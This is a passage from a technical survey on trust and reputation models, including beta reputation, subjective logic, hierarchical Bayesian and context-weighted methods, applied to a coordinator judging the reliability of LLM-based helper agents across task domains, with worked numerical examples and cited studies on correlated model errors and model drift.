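In simulations with 50 transactions per step, this adaptive weight beat every fixed discount for a provider that was good 90% of the time. For providers that drifted or turned bad halfway through, heavy fixed forgetting also gave accurate predictions, but it left little evidence and therefore low certainty. No method could predict a provider that switched between good and bad every two steps. Wang and colleagues then predicted the ratings of five Amazon sellers. The adaptive method had an average error of 0.34, compared with 0.35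 for the best fixed discount. This difference means little with only five sellers, but the adaptive method did at least as well without needing the best discount to be found in hindsight. It would have much less data in the case of four contract summaries.

### Which assumptions fail for LLM agents

The basic method assumes binary outcomes, independent trials, a stable success rate and honest feedback. All four assumptions can fail for agents built on language models, though the assumption of binary outcomes is the easiest to replace.

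A contract summary can be mostly right. Jøsang and Ismail allow for this with fractional feedback, such as half good and half bad, but that cannot distinguish a consistently mediocre helper from an erratic one. Jøsang and Haller extend the method to any number of rating levels with the Dirichlet distribution, which generalizes the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. With k levels and an even starting point, the probability that the next rating will be at level i is:

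(number of ratings at level i + 2/k) / (total number of ratings + 2)

Suppose one helper receives ten ratings of 3 on a five-point scale, while another receives five 1s and five 5s. On a single scale from 0 to 1, both score 0.5. The Dirichlet version gives the first helper an 87% chance of another 3, and the second a 45% chance each of a 1 or a 5. The first helper would be the better choice for a passable draft that nobody will check. The second might be better if someone can easily spot and discard bad drafts.

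Trials within one conversation are often not independent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns, and edited the history so that a chosen share of the models' earlier answers were wrong. Models made more new errors when more of their earlier answers were wrong, although models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected.

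On harder problems, reasoning does not fully solve this. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each before producing their own. Performance generally dropped by 10–20%, and the models did worse even when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong. The drop was much smaller for the strongest models. On one set of competition problems, a single wrong solution reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 88.8% to 88.1% and that of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 51.9% to 17.5%. A weaker helper's failures may therefore cluster within a session, so ten queries in one session are weaker evidence than ten in separate sessions.

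Repeating the same task also provides less information than the number of runs suggests. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found that a model's repeated answers varied independently around its average error on each question, but repetition cannot remove that average error. Ten runs on one contract show how well the helper handles that contract, but they may be little better than one run as evidence of how well it handles contracts in general.

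An agent's success rate can also change while its name stays the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent hourly test requests to 189 model services for more than four months and detected 37 likely changes. Their test can detect very small changes, so many of the 37 may not have affected success rates. But Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made its coding agent worse while the underlying models kept their names. One reduced the default amount of reasoning, another was a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and the third was an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic had undone all three by 20 April. A track record from February would have overstated the agent's reliability in late March, and one from late March could have understated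 it in May. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) and *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) both use beta scores with forgetting for LLM agents.

Dishonest feedback was a problem long before AI agents. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built good ratings through honest sales and by praising each other. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a protocol for publishing ratings of AI agents on blockchains. On the three blockchains they examined, they flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as coordinated because the reviewers' accounts shared a source of funding. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. Reviewers also used incompatible scales, sometimes mixing 0–5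 and 0–100 under the same label.

Shared funding does not prove fraud, but adding up such ratings would give a large count based on very little evidence. In the running example, twenty invented good reports would raise the helper's contract score from 0.50 to 23/26, or 0.88, as high as its score for queries. The coordinator can prevent this by counting only outcomes it has verified itself, but then it has only four contract summaries to count.

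## Subjective logic: representing ignorance and using other agents' reports

Other agents may have seen the helper summarize many more contracts than the coordinator has, but some of them may be careless or have a reason to lie. Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed around the same time as beta reputation, is a probabilistic logic for situations like this. It represents both how much evidence a judgement is based on and how favourable that evidence is, and it has rules for weakening and combining other agents' reports.

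### Opinions

An opinion in subjective logic is a judgement split into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which sum to one, together with a base rate a. The base rate is the probability of success that the trustor assumes before it has any evidence about this particular trustee. The expected probability of success is:

b + a × u

An agent can calculate its opinion from a track record of r good and s bad outcomes:

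b = r / (r + s + 2)

d = s / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With a base rate of 0.5, the expected probability equals the beta reputation score. The table adds two records to those in the running example.

| Record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untried helper | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Contract summaries (2 good, 2 bad) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
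| Another helper (50 good, 50 bad) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Database queries (45 good, 5 bad) | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.88 |

The first three records have the same expected probability for different reasons. The coordinator knows nothing about the untried helper, which could turn out to be excellent or useless, but it knows fairly precisely that the helper with 100 outcomes fails about half the time.

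A coordinator can set a different base rate for each domain. Suppose agents of this kind usually get 90% of queries and 30% of contract summaries right. An untried helper would then start with an expected probability of 0.9 for queries and 0.3 for contracts. In the running example, the expected probability would fall from 0.50 to 0.43 for contracts but rise only from 0.88 to 0.90 for queries. The base rate affects the estimate most when the record is short, so a badly chosen one does the most harm then.

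An opinion contains no more information about the helper than the counts and the base rate do. Anyone can recover the counts from it, since r = 2b/u and s = 2d/u, unless the uncertainty u is 0, which would take infinite evidence. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone, 2014) points out that an opinion with no uncertainty overwhelms any other that an agent combines with it. A language model asked for its opinion of another agent could easily answer b = 0.9, d = 0.1 and u = 0, so it is safer to have agents report counts than to let them pick the three numbers.

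### Discounting and fusing reports

Discounting weakens a report according to how far the trustor trusts its source. Suppose the coordinator's opinion of a recommender has belief B, disbelief D and uncertainty U, and the recommender's opinion of a helper is (b, d, u). Jøsang's rule gives the coordinator this opinion of the helper:

new b = B × b

new d = B × d

new u = D + U + B × u

If the coordinator's opinion of the recommender is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and the recommender reports (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the new belief is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and the new disbelief is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The new uncertainty is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected probability is 0.71, down from 0.85 in the report.

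Disbelief in the recommender turns into uncertainty about the helper. A report from a known liar therefore leaves the coordinator ignorant rather than convinced of the opposite. This is prudent because liars sometimes tell the truth, but it wastes information if a source is wrong in a predictable way, such as always rating agents a little too high.

Fusion combines opinions that rest on independent evidence. Jøsang's fusion rule is equivalent to converting each opinion into counts, adding the counts and converting the totals back into an opinion. The discounted report above counts as 2.09 good outcomes and 0.26 bad ones. Adding the coordinator's own two good and two bad summaries gives an opinion of (0.49, 0.27, 0.24), with an expected probability of 0.61. Without discounting, the report would have counted as 16 good and 2 bad outcomes and raised the expected probability to 0.79.

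### Trusting an agent's work and trusting its recommendations

Functional trust is trust in an agent to do a task, and referral trust is trust in its recommendations of others for that task. In subjective logic, the last link in a chain of trust has to be functional trust, and every earlier link has to be referral trust.

Suppose the helper that is good at queries vouches for another agent's contract summaries, again with the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The coordinator has never seen how any of the helper's recommendations turned out, so its referral opinion of the helper is (0, 0, 1), and discounting the report with that opinion gives (0, 0, 1). Discounting it with the coordinator's belief of 0.87 in the helper's queries would instead give (0.69, 0.09, 0.22), but being good at queries is little evidence that the helper would notice a missing clause in another agent's summary, or would mention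 it.

Conversely, an agent that writes poor summaries may be a good judge of them, since comparing a summary with the contract can be easier than writing one. An agent that does excellent work may still have an incentive to run down a competitor. According to Škorić and colleagues, reputation systems that automatically pass trust along chains usually assume that agents who are honest in transactions also rate others honestly, which is often false.

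Jøsang's rule weights a report by B alone, so a report from an unknown recommender gets no weight. Škorić and colleagues note that it would make equal sense to weight the report by B + a × U, the expected probability that the recommender is trustworthy. With a base rate a of 0.5, an unknown recommender's report would then get half weight. This seems reasonable inside one company, but not on an open network where anyone can create a hundred new recommenders.

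### Should conflicting evidence increase uncertainty?

In Jøsang's formulas, uncertainty depends only on the number of outcomes, so four successes leave a trustor as uncertain as two successes and two failures. Wang and Singh, in *Evidence-Based Trust*, argue that conflicting evidence should leave it less certain. They measure certainty by how far the beta distribution f(p) departs from a flat one:

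c = ½ ∫₀¹ |f(p) − 1| dp

With no evidence, f(p) is 1 everywhere and certainty, c, is zero. Certainty approaches 1 as the distribution narrows to a single success rate. Wang and Singh divide c between belief and disbelief in proportion to the good and bad outcomes, and the remaining 1 − c is uncertainty.

Wang and Singh's measure gives a certainty of 0.54 for four successes, 0.35 for three successes and a failure, and 0.29 for two of each. Jøsang's formulas above give 0.67 in all three cases. New evidence can also reduce certainty on Wang and Singh's measure, which falls from 0.54 to 0.41 when a failure follows four successes. The helper's contract record would become about (0.15, 0.15, 0.71) on this measure.

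Škorić and colleagues defend the form of Jøsang's formulas by deriving it from four requirements. The ratio of belief to disbelief should match the ratio of good to bad outcomes, and belief, disbelief and uncertainty should sum to one. Uncertainty should be total when there is no evidence and vanish as evidence grows without limit. They conclude that only Jøsang's form meets these requirements, although another constant could replace the 2. Their conclusion can't be right, because Wang and Singh's measure also meets all four.

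Wang and Singh also predicted the ratings of five Amazon sellers, and their method had smaller errors than Jøsang's for all five. However, they used belief alone as each method's forecast, when the proper forecast in subjective logic is b + a × u. The test therefore provides little evidence about which measure of uncertainty is better.

The dispute is largely about what "uncertainty" should mean. Jøsang's u measures how little evidence there is, while Wang and Singh's measures how spread out the plausible success rates are. An agent can recover the same counts from either. The choice can affect the result of discounting, but it makes little difference in Wang and Singh's own example. Alice has had eight good and two bad transactions with Charlie, and Bob has had one good and four bad. Jon, who is deciding whether to trust Charlie, has a belief of 0.2 in Alice and 0.9 in Bob. Because he trusts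 Bob much more, discounting leaves him with the equivalent of 1.2 good and 3.2 bad outcomes, although the raw total was nine good and six bad. Jøsang's formulas would have given a similar result, 1.0 good and 3.0 bad.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Škorić and colleagues raise a more serious problem, which is that the result of Jøsang's rules can depend on the order of the steps. In their example, Bob tests the medicinal qualities of chocolate on Monday and again on Tuesday, forming the opinions (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Alice's opinion of Bob's recommendations is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). If she fuses his two opinions and then discounts the result, she gets (0.23, 0.32, 0.45). If she discounts each one first and then fuses them, she gets (0.31, 0.34, 0.35). The second answer is more certain because it counts her opinion of Bob twice, as if it were extra evidence about chocolate.

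The usual remedy is to rearrange the calculation so that each trust link appears only once. This is impossible in some networks with interlocking paths or loops, so the trustor has to discard links and the information in them. Škorić and colleagues' alternative, Evidence-Based Subjective Logic, discounts the outcome counts instead of the opinion. The trustor multiplies the numbers of good and bad outcomes in a report by a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on its trust in the source. Bob's two opinions together amount to 9.3 good and 13.3 bad outcomes. If Alice uses her belief of 0.6 as the weight, these become 5.6 and 8, and her opinion is (0.36, 0.51, 0.13) whether she combines Bob's opinions before or after discounting them.

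The evidence-based rule solves the ordering problem but lets reports count for much more. Under Jøsang's rule, a recommender in whom the coordinator has a belief of 0.6 can never contribute more than the equivalent of three outcomes, however many it has seen. Škorić and colleagues consider this kind of loss a flaw because most of a well-informed source's evidence disappears, but it also protects against liars. If the coordinator's belief in a source is only 0.1 and the source claims to have seen 1,000 good outcomes, Jøsang's rule counts the claim as 0.22 good outcomes. The evidence-based rule counts it as 100 if the weight equals the belief. A coordinator using the evidence-based rule should therefore cap the size of reports or give doubtful sources almost no weight. Škorić and colleagues leave the exact weight open and did not test their system against attacks.

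Neither rule detects when two sources have observed the same event, so the trustor has to avoid counting any outcome twice.

### An experiment on the rules

In *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*, Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013) propose alternatives to Jøsang's rules and test them against his. They set three requirements for discounting. If a source is completely certain that a claim is true, the trustor's opinion of the claim should equal its opinion of the source. If the source is completely ignorant, the trustor should be too. Belief in the claim should never exceed belief in the source. Jøsang's rule fails the first requirement, because a certain report from the recommender above gives (0.6, 0, 0.4) instead of (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). They devised four discounting rules that meet all three requirements, and paired them with a fusion rule that averages opinions, giving more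 weight to trusted sources.

They simulated networks of 50 agents, each with a random probability of answering truthfully. Each agent had a 5% to 25% chance of being linked to any other. Agents first asked their neighbours between 2 and 29 times about a fact that everyone knew, and formed opinions of them from the answers. One agent then explored the network by asking for opinions about agents it had never dealt with, and received random opinions from those that lied. Across 12,500 explorations, the researchers compared the explorer's opinions with each agent's true probability of telling the truth.

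The best new rule had a median error in expected probability of 0.141, compared with 0.144 for Jøsang's rules. The other three new rules did worse than Jøsang's. On a second measure, the distance between whole opinions, the best new rule was clearly better, with a median of 0.415 against 0.585 for Jøsang's. Cerutti and colleagues describe these as improvements of about 5% and 56%, but those figures come from a statistical test that ranks the differences. The medians themselves were about 2% and 29% lower.

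The larger improvement is also less meaningful because the researchers' ideal opinion has no uncertainty. A rule can get closer to that ideal just by producing less uncertain opinions, even if the explorer has little evidence. The experiment also changed discounting and fusion together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. A single probability governed both an agent's own answers and its reports about others, which made functional and referral trust the same by design.

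The best-performing rule would be risky outside the simulation. If a source reports (0, 1, 0), meaning certain failure, the trustor's opinion also becomes (0, 1, 0), however little it trusts the source. If the only source were a competitor, it could ruin a good helper's reputation with one report. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the simplest of their four rules, but the best-performing rule also has it.

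### Deciding whether a record applies

The same mathematical rule makes more sense for its original purpose, which Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013) describe in *Context-dependent Trust Decisions with Subjective Logic*. The trustor forms one opinion of the trustee from the trustee's record and another about whether that record holds in the present situation. In their example, a military analyst relies on a sensor with a history of random failures. If engineers have just serviced the sensor, the analyst has no reason to depart from the record. The analyst should disbelieve a reading taken after a sandstorm, when the sensor usually fails. If the sensor is in enemy territory, where someone may be feeding it false data, the analyst should be uncertain. The belief that results from combining the two opinions should never exceed the belief based on the record alone. None of the 11 existing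 operators that Cerutti and colleagues checked meets all these requirements.

Their operator moves the trustor's opinion towards disbelief or uncertainty, depending on the kind of doubt. Suppose the helper's next query involves an unfamiliar database. If the coordinator is half convinced that the query record applies and otherwise uncertain, its confidence is (0.5, 0, 0.5). The opinion of (0.87, 0.10, 0.04) then becomes (0.43, 0.05, 0.52), with an expected probability of 0.69. If the other half is disbelief instead of uncertainty, the opinion becomes (0.43, 0.55, 0.02) and the expected probability is 0.44.

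This works for the sandstorm because the analyst has evidence that sandstorms cause failures. It works less well when a record is irrelevant. A coordinator that is sure the query record is irrelevant to contracts should be ignorant about contracts. It would have to enter that judgment as uncertainty, because entering it as disbelief would mean expecting failure.

The cap on belief is also questionable. If nearly all the sensor's failures followed sandstorms, it deserves more trust on a clear day than its overall record suggests. Cerutti and colleagues don't explain how to work out the confidence opinion from the context, which is the hardest part of the problem.

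### Learning which sources to believe

Discounting needs an opinion of each source, which a trustor can form by checking how accurate the source's past reports were. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) presents a trust model that does this. The model uses beta distributions and keeps separate assessments for different kinds of obligation.

TRAVOS also includes a rule for when to ask other agents. The trustor calculates the probability that the trustee's true success rate lies within a chosen margin of the estimate, and seeks reports only if this probability is below a chosen threshold. In the running example, with a margin of 0.1, the probability is about 98% for queries and 37% for contracts, so a coordinator that requires 95% would ask only about contracts. For queries, the effort of asking and the risk of being misled could outweigh the small gain in accuracy.

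Teacy and colleagues explain that reports are as good as the trustor's own observations only if the trustee treats everyone alike and the sources report truthfully. The sources must also mean the same thing by success as the trustor does. An agent that approves any summary with the right price and end date will rate a helper more highly than an agent that checks every clause would. Teacy (2006), in *Agent-Based Trust and Reputation in the Context of Inaccurate Information Sources*, likewise attributes unreliable reports to lying or to a different view of the world.

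A coordinator can deal with both dishonest and lenient recommenders by checking their past reports against its own experience. Suppose a recommender has rated 20 agents at about 90%, and those agents have then succeeded half the time for the coordinator. The recommender's next rating of 90% deserves little weight, whatever the reason for the error. This check requires the coordinator to have worked with enough of the rated agents itself, so new coordinators are the least able to use it, even though they most need other agents' reports.

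Other systems give less weight to sources that disagree with the majority. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (Song and Barber, 2026) describes one that does this to users whose ratings often differ from everyone else's. This method needs no history of checked reports, but it relies on inaccurate raters being a minority. If nine reviewers overlook the same missing clause and a tenth notices it, such a system will penalize the tenth.

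### Reports from agents built on the same model

Nine reviewers are much more likely to make the same mistake if they all run on the same language model. Suppose a reviewer misses the fault in 20% of faulty summaries. Two independent reviewers would both miss it in 4%. But if the second reviewer misses 90% of the faults the first misses, both will miss it in 18%, and the second approval will add almost no evidence. Fusing their reports as independent evidence would make the coordinator far too confident.

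*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that, across 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% of the time. The figure was 97% for two related Llama models, one of which appears to be a version of the other that can also process images. This pair is the closest the study comes to testing two copies of one model.

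Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. These questions made up about 22% of the total. If two models were each wrong 22% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 5% of questions.

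The 60% figure describes which wrong answer the models chose. It doesn't measure how often they were wrong together, which matters more for reviewers that only approve or reject. The models in the study are now old, but newer ones are unlikely to be more independent, because the more accurate models in the study shared more errors.

Shared errors also distort a track record when a model does the grading. In the same study, models graded one another's answers against their own. Each overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and some gave especially inflated scores to models from the same developer. A coordinator that grades a weaker helper built on a related model will probably record too many successes. Grading more of the helper's work would reduce u, the uncertainty in the coordinator's opinion, but would not correct the inflated score, because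 u measures a lack of evidence, not bias.

Copies of one model can still provide useful evidence if something other than the copies determines whether the helper succeeded. If ten copies each give the helper a different contract and a lawyer checks every summary, the coordinator has ten separate outcomes. If the copies grade the summaries themselves, the coordinator should give their reports less weight. By a standard statistical formula, n reports with a correlation of ρ between each pair count as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reports. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reports count as about 1.8, and no number of reports counts as more than two. To estimate the correlation, the coordinator needs cases in which it later learned the truth.

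## How far trust in one domain should carry over to another

The coordinator in the running example has seen the helper's results on fifty queries but only four contract summaries. Judging the next summary by the contract record alone gives a score of 0.50, while pooling the two records gives 0.86. Neither score is satisfactory. A success rate measured from four summaries is typically off by about 0.2 through chance alone. The query record is long enough to give a precise rate, but it measures a different skill.

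Which error is worse depends on how similar the two domains are. If the helper's true success rates on queries and contracts differ by only 0.1, the query record is the better guide to contracts. If they differ by 0.4, four summaries are a better guide than fifty queries. After 100 summaries the chance error would be about 0.05, so the coordinator would have little reason to look at queries. *Representing Context for Multiagent Trust Modeling* (Bradshaw, Rehák and colleagues) describes this as a trade-off between data efficiency and data relevance. A trustor that accepts only closely relevant evidence needs more observations to learn anything.

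### Partial pooling

Partial pooling lets evidence from one domain inform another at reduced weight. Suppose the coordinator decides that the whole query record is worth w contract summaries. The helper's query score is 46/52, or 0.885, so the coordinator starts with 0.885 × w imaginary successes out of w and then adds the real summaries:

trust in contract summaries = (0.885 × w + 2) / (w + 4)

These imaginary outcomes replace the one success and one failure that beta reputation normally starts with. If the query record counts as four observations, the result is (3.54 + 2)/(4 + 4), or about 0.69.

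| Weight of the query record (w) | Trust in contract summaries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.82 |
| 52 | 0.86 |

At w = 52 the query record counts in full and the answer equals the pooled score. Raising w from 0 to 4 changes the answer more than raising it from 4 to 52, so even a small weight on the queries matters a lot when there are only four summaries. The weight matters less when there are more summaries. If the helper had got 20 of 40 right, w = 4 would give 0.54 and w = 10 would give 0.58.

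Four summaries from one helper reveal almost nothing about the right value of w. But a coordinator that has worked with many agents can look at how far each agent's contract rate strays from its query rate. If m is the query score and g is the standard deviation of those gaps, then:

w = m(1 − m) / g² − 1

For a query score of 0.885, a typical gap of 0.05 gives a weight of about 40 and a trust of 0.85. A gap of 0.14 gives a weight of about 4, as in the example above. A gap of 0.3 gives a weight of 0.1, so the query record counts for almost nothing.

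The formula is meant to use the gaps between true success rates, but short records exaggerate them. If the right weight were 4 but the coordinator had seen only four summaries from each agent, chance would widen the observed gaps to about 0.20 and the formula would give 1.5. The coordinator has to subtract the variation expected from chance.

A more serious problem is that contracts may be harder than queries for all agents. Suppose agents average 0.85 on queries and 0.55 on contracts. The helper is 0.035 better than average at queries, so even if that whole advantage carries over, the coordinator should expect a contract rate of about 0.585 before seeing any summaries. With w = 4, the four summaries then bring trust to (2.34 + 2)/8, or 0.54 instead of 0.69. This correction changes the trust estimate more than raising the weight from 4 to 10 did. The coordinator should carry over how the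 helper compares with other agents rather than its raw success rate on queries.

### Learning the connection from many agents

A hierarchical Bayesian model jointly estimates the average for each domain, the spread around it and the connection between domains. Teacy, Luck and colleagues describe one such model, HABIT, in *An Efficient and Versatile Approach to Trust and Reputation*. HABIT is a later model by some of the researchers behind TRAVOS, and it has two levels. The lower level has a set of parameters for each trustor-trustee pair, such as the trustee's success rate with that trustor. The upper level describes how those parameters vary and correlate across all trustees. A trustor that knows little about one trustee can therefore draw on what it has learned about trustees in general.

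HABIT mainly uses the upper level to connect different observers' views of a trustee. For example, it can learn that one reviewer's three stars usually mean what the trustor would call five. The same structure could represent a helper's success rates on queries and on contracts. One version of HABIT models the parameters with a multivariate normal distribution, which has an average for each parameter and a covariance for each pair. If this version were applied to domains, each domain would have its own average, so the model would automatically correct for harder tasks.

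Another version compares the trustee with every agent the trustor already knows. Suppose the coordinator knows two agents, A and B, whose query records match the helper's. A got 9 of 10 contract summaries right and B got 3 of 10. The helper's two successes and two failures on summaries are about 2.2 times as likely from an agent with B's record as from one with A's, so B gets a weight of 0.69 and A gets 0.31. The model then adds the helper's own summary results to each record, which gives scores of 12/16 for A and 6/16 for B. The weighted average is 0.49. (This leaves out the small weight that HABIT reserves for the possibility that the helper resembles no agent seen so far.) The helper's good query record doesn't raise trust in its summaries here, because B has a matching query record and is still bad at summarizing contracts.

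Teacy and colleagues tested how well HABIT predicts a stranger's behaviour from that of others in its group. Each simulated trustor had observed several other agents, such as 7 or 20, but had no information about the stranger. The researchers varied how alike the agents were. As evidence of similarity grew, all three versions of HABIT predicted better than a benchmark that treated every behaviour as equally likely. Without such evidence, they did no worse. BLADE, an earlier Bayesian model that learns how to interpret each source's reports, does not connect one trustee with another, and it only matched the benchmark.

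Carry-over should work this way, with borrowed evidence counting only as far as the data support it. But Teacy and colleagues varied the similarity between agents, not between tasks, so their experiment supports the statistical method without showing that any two domains are alike. Nunes, Taylor and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explaining Reputation Assessments* that HABIT also assumes an agent's pattern of behaviour never changes.

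The main obstacle for a coordinator is having too little data. The number of correlations between domains grows from one with two domains to 190 with twenty. A coordinator that has worked with a dozen helpers cannot estimate that many, so it has to assume some structure among its domains.

### Weighting evidence by distance

Bradshaw and colleagues place situations on a map with one dimension for each feature. The further the trustor's evidence lies from the present case, the less it counts. In their example, an aid organization hires transport companies after a disaster, and the features are the type of cargo, its size and the quality of the roads. Distances depend on ratios, so 20 and 30 tons are further apart than 2,000 and 2,010. Evidence at distance d has weight e^(−d), which is 1 for an identical situation and falls towards zero as d grows.

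The system keeps scores at a limited number of reference points because it would be impossible to store one for every point on the map. Each new outcome changes the scores at nearby points the most. A regular grid needed 2,197 points per company, while a clustering method that put points only where shipments had occurred needed about 12 and gave slightly better results.

In the simulation, companies quoted a price, and the real cost depended on how much cargo they lost. When a company's reliability was the same in every situation, a single overall score did slightly better than the map because it learned faster. When reliability depended on the cargo, the map easily beat the single score and soon came close to the best possible choices. The map still solved the problem when all three features mattered, but took longer to learn.

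The trustor has to choose a scale for each dimension, a choice Bradshaw and colleagues call crucial. In the three-feature problem, the suitable scaling used a multiplier of 4 for all three dimensions, so a point on the map for shipments of twice the size got a weight of only 1/16. The unsuitable scaling used a multiplier of 1 for size and roads, which gave the same point a weight of 1/2, so the trustor mixed evidence about small loads with evidence about large ones. In practice, a trustor has to learn the right scale, which requires the same kind of data as learning correlations.

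The simplest version would cause trouble in the running example because it takes a weighted average of the scores at the reference points, which doesn't reflect how far away the evidence is. If the helper had never summarized a contract, the average would be its query score, however distant queries were from contract summaries. Keeping the weighted counts of successes and failures, as in partial pooling, would avoid this.

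But distant evidence could still accumulate. At a distance of about 2.5, each query counts as 0.08 of a summary, so fifty queries count as four. Five hundred would count as 40 and push trust in contracts to about 0.86, whereas partial pooling at w = 4 would keep it at 0.70. This ceiling is right, because more queries improve the estimate of how good the helper is at queries without making queries any more like contracts.

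### Splitting a task into its parts

Two domains may be related because they share a component skill. A contract summary needs the right payment figures and the right clauses, and a helper's query record may say something about the figures. Sabater and Sierra, in *REGRET*, represent such relations with an ontology, which here means a tree of the aspects that make up a reputation. For one buyer, a good seller might be:

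0.2 × delivery date + 0.2 × price + 0.6 × product quality

Each aspect has its own score between −1 and 1, averaged over past dealings with more weight on recent ones. Each also has a measure of reliability, which rises with the number of dealings and falls if the ratings vary a lot. An aspect can have aspects of its own, forming a tree, and every agent can choose its own tree and weights.

The weights express how much the buyer cares about each aspect, not how strongly one aspect predicts another. They also let a strength offset a weakness. A seller with perfect scores for delivery and price but −0.5 for quality still gets a positive score of 0.1. This may suit a shopper, but one bad part can make a contract summary fail. If the helper gets the figures right 90% of the time and the clauses right 50% of the time, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give a score of 0.62, but the chance that both are right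 is only 0.45 if the errors are independent.

Sabater and Sierra's main experiment gives little evidence about whether the tree of aspects is useful. Travellers made 45 trips, choosing each time among three travel agencies picked at random from 36, which were divided among four tour operators. One traveller judged an agency only by its own dealings with that agency, while another gave equal weight to its dealings with other agencies of the same operator. The second traveller improved faster and came closer to the best possible choices. But both used the same tree, so the difference shows the value of information about groups. Each operator's agencies were also either all good or all bad, at hotels and guided tours alike, so the experiment didn't test the case where a trustor would need the tree, when an agency is good at one thing and bad at another. Sabater and Sierra say that more experiments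 are needed.

A trustor could learn the weights instead of choosing them. In *Personalized multi-faceted trust modeling to determine trust links in social media*, Parmentier, Cohen and colleagues (2021) do this with data from the review site Yelp. They group similar users and fit a separate model for each group, because people differ in what makes them trust someone. Similarly, a law firm and a marketing team could need different weights for the same helper's summaries.

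### Judging a stranger by its group

A new helper has no record in any domain, but the coordinator may know which company runs it and which model it uses. *Trust beyond reputation* (Liu, Datta and Rzadca, 2011) describes StereoTrust, a trust model that groups agents by such shared features and pools the trustor's own experience with each group. It calculates a beta score for each group as if the group were a single agent. If the new helper belongs to several groups, StereoTrust averages their scores, giving more weight to groups the trustor has dealt with more often.

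Liu and colleagues tried this on Epinions, a site where users wrote product reviews and rated one another's. The groups were product categories, so the test was whether a reviewer's interests predict the quality of their reviews. The average error was about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the method fitted poorly because it overestimated weak reviewers. More than 91% of ratings were in the top two grades, so most trustors had too few bad experiences to form an unfavourable stereotype of anyone.

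The same weakness appeared in a simulated community where 40% of agents were dishonest and tended to review different products than honest agents did. Stereotypes had an average error of 0.26 for dishonest agents, where mistakes would matter most, compared with 0.13 for honest ones.

A refined version splits each group into agents that have mostly served the trustor well and agents that have mostly served it badly. The trustor asks other agents how often the stranger succeeded with them, then weights the two subgroups by how close their success rates are to the reported rate. This halved the error on Epinions to 0.05 and brought it to about 0.10 for both honest and dishonest agents in the simulation.

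It is hard to tell how much of that improvement comes from the groups. Suppose the good subgroup succeeds 90% of the time, the bad one 30%, and others report 80% for the stranger. The weights are then 5/6 and 1/6, so the weighted average is also 80%. The average matches the report whenever the report lies between the two subgroups' rates, apart from small differences in how Liu and colleagues calculate those rates. Yet simply averaging the opinions of agents in the good subgroups gave an error of 0.13 on Epinions, so something else in the method must have helped.

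*Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems* (Burnett, Norman and Sycara, 2013) also lets agents share stereotypes and use them to detect bias in other agents' opinions. A stereotype can serve as the base rate in subjective logic. Teacy and colleagues object that Burnett's approach ignores how much evidence supports each stereotype. One dealing with one agent can then affect a newcomer's starting score as much as a hundred dealings would.

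Stereotypes could work better for AI agents than for people, because two agents with the same model, instructions and tools are practically the same agent, while two employees of one company have different minds. A coordinator could reasonably apply nearly all of one agent's track record to the other. There is less reason to do so if the agents share only a model, because an agent that can search a contract may succeed where one that receives only the first ten pages fails.

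### Where to draw the lines for language models

Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models' results on 27 tasks and found three underlying factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that one general dimension accounted for most of the variation in public models' scores on standard benchmarks.

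These results justify some carry-over, but probably less than they seem to. Both studies covered models that are now old, weak and strong alike. When models differ that much in overall ability, the stronger ones will do better at almost everything. A coordinator usually chooses among helpers of similar overall ability, so their particular strengths and weaknesses matter more. Also, a high correlation means that models that do better at one task tend to do better at the other, but every model could still be far worse at contracts than at queries.

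A model's reliability can vary widely even within one subject. Cheng and colleagues found that one wrong solution in the prompt can cut a small model's accuracy on competition problems by about two thirds, so its usual record would greatly overstate its accuracy in that case. Solving problems from scratch and solving them after reading a wrong solution can therefore be different domains for a language model.

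A coordinator should therefore be ready to divide tasks by features that a human manager might overlook, such as the length of the input, the tools available, the instructions in force and whether another agent's work is in the prompt. *Trust Modeling with Context Representation and Generalized Identities* (2007) extends the map of situations in a way that could help, by attaching trust to combinations of an agent's features and the situation instead of to a fixed name. For an AI agent, the features could include the underlying model and its version.

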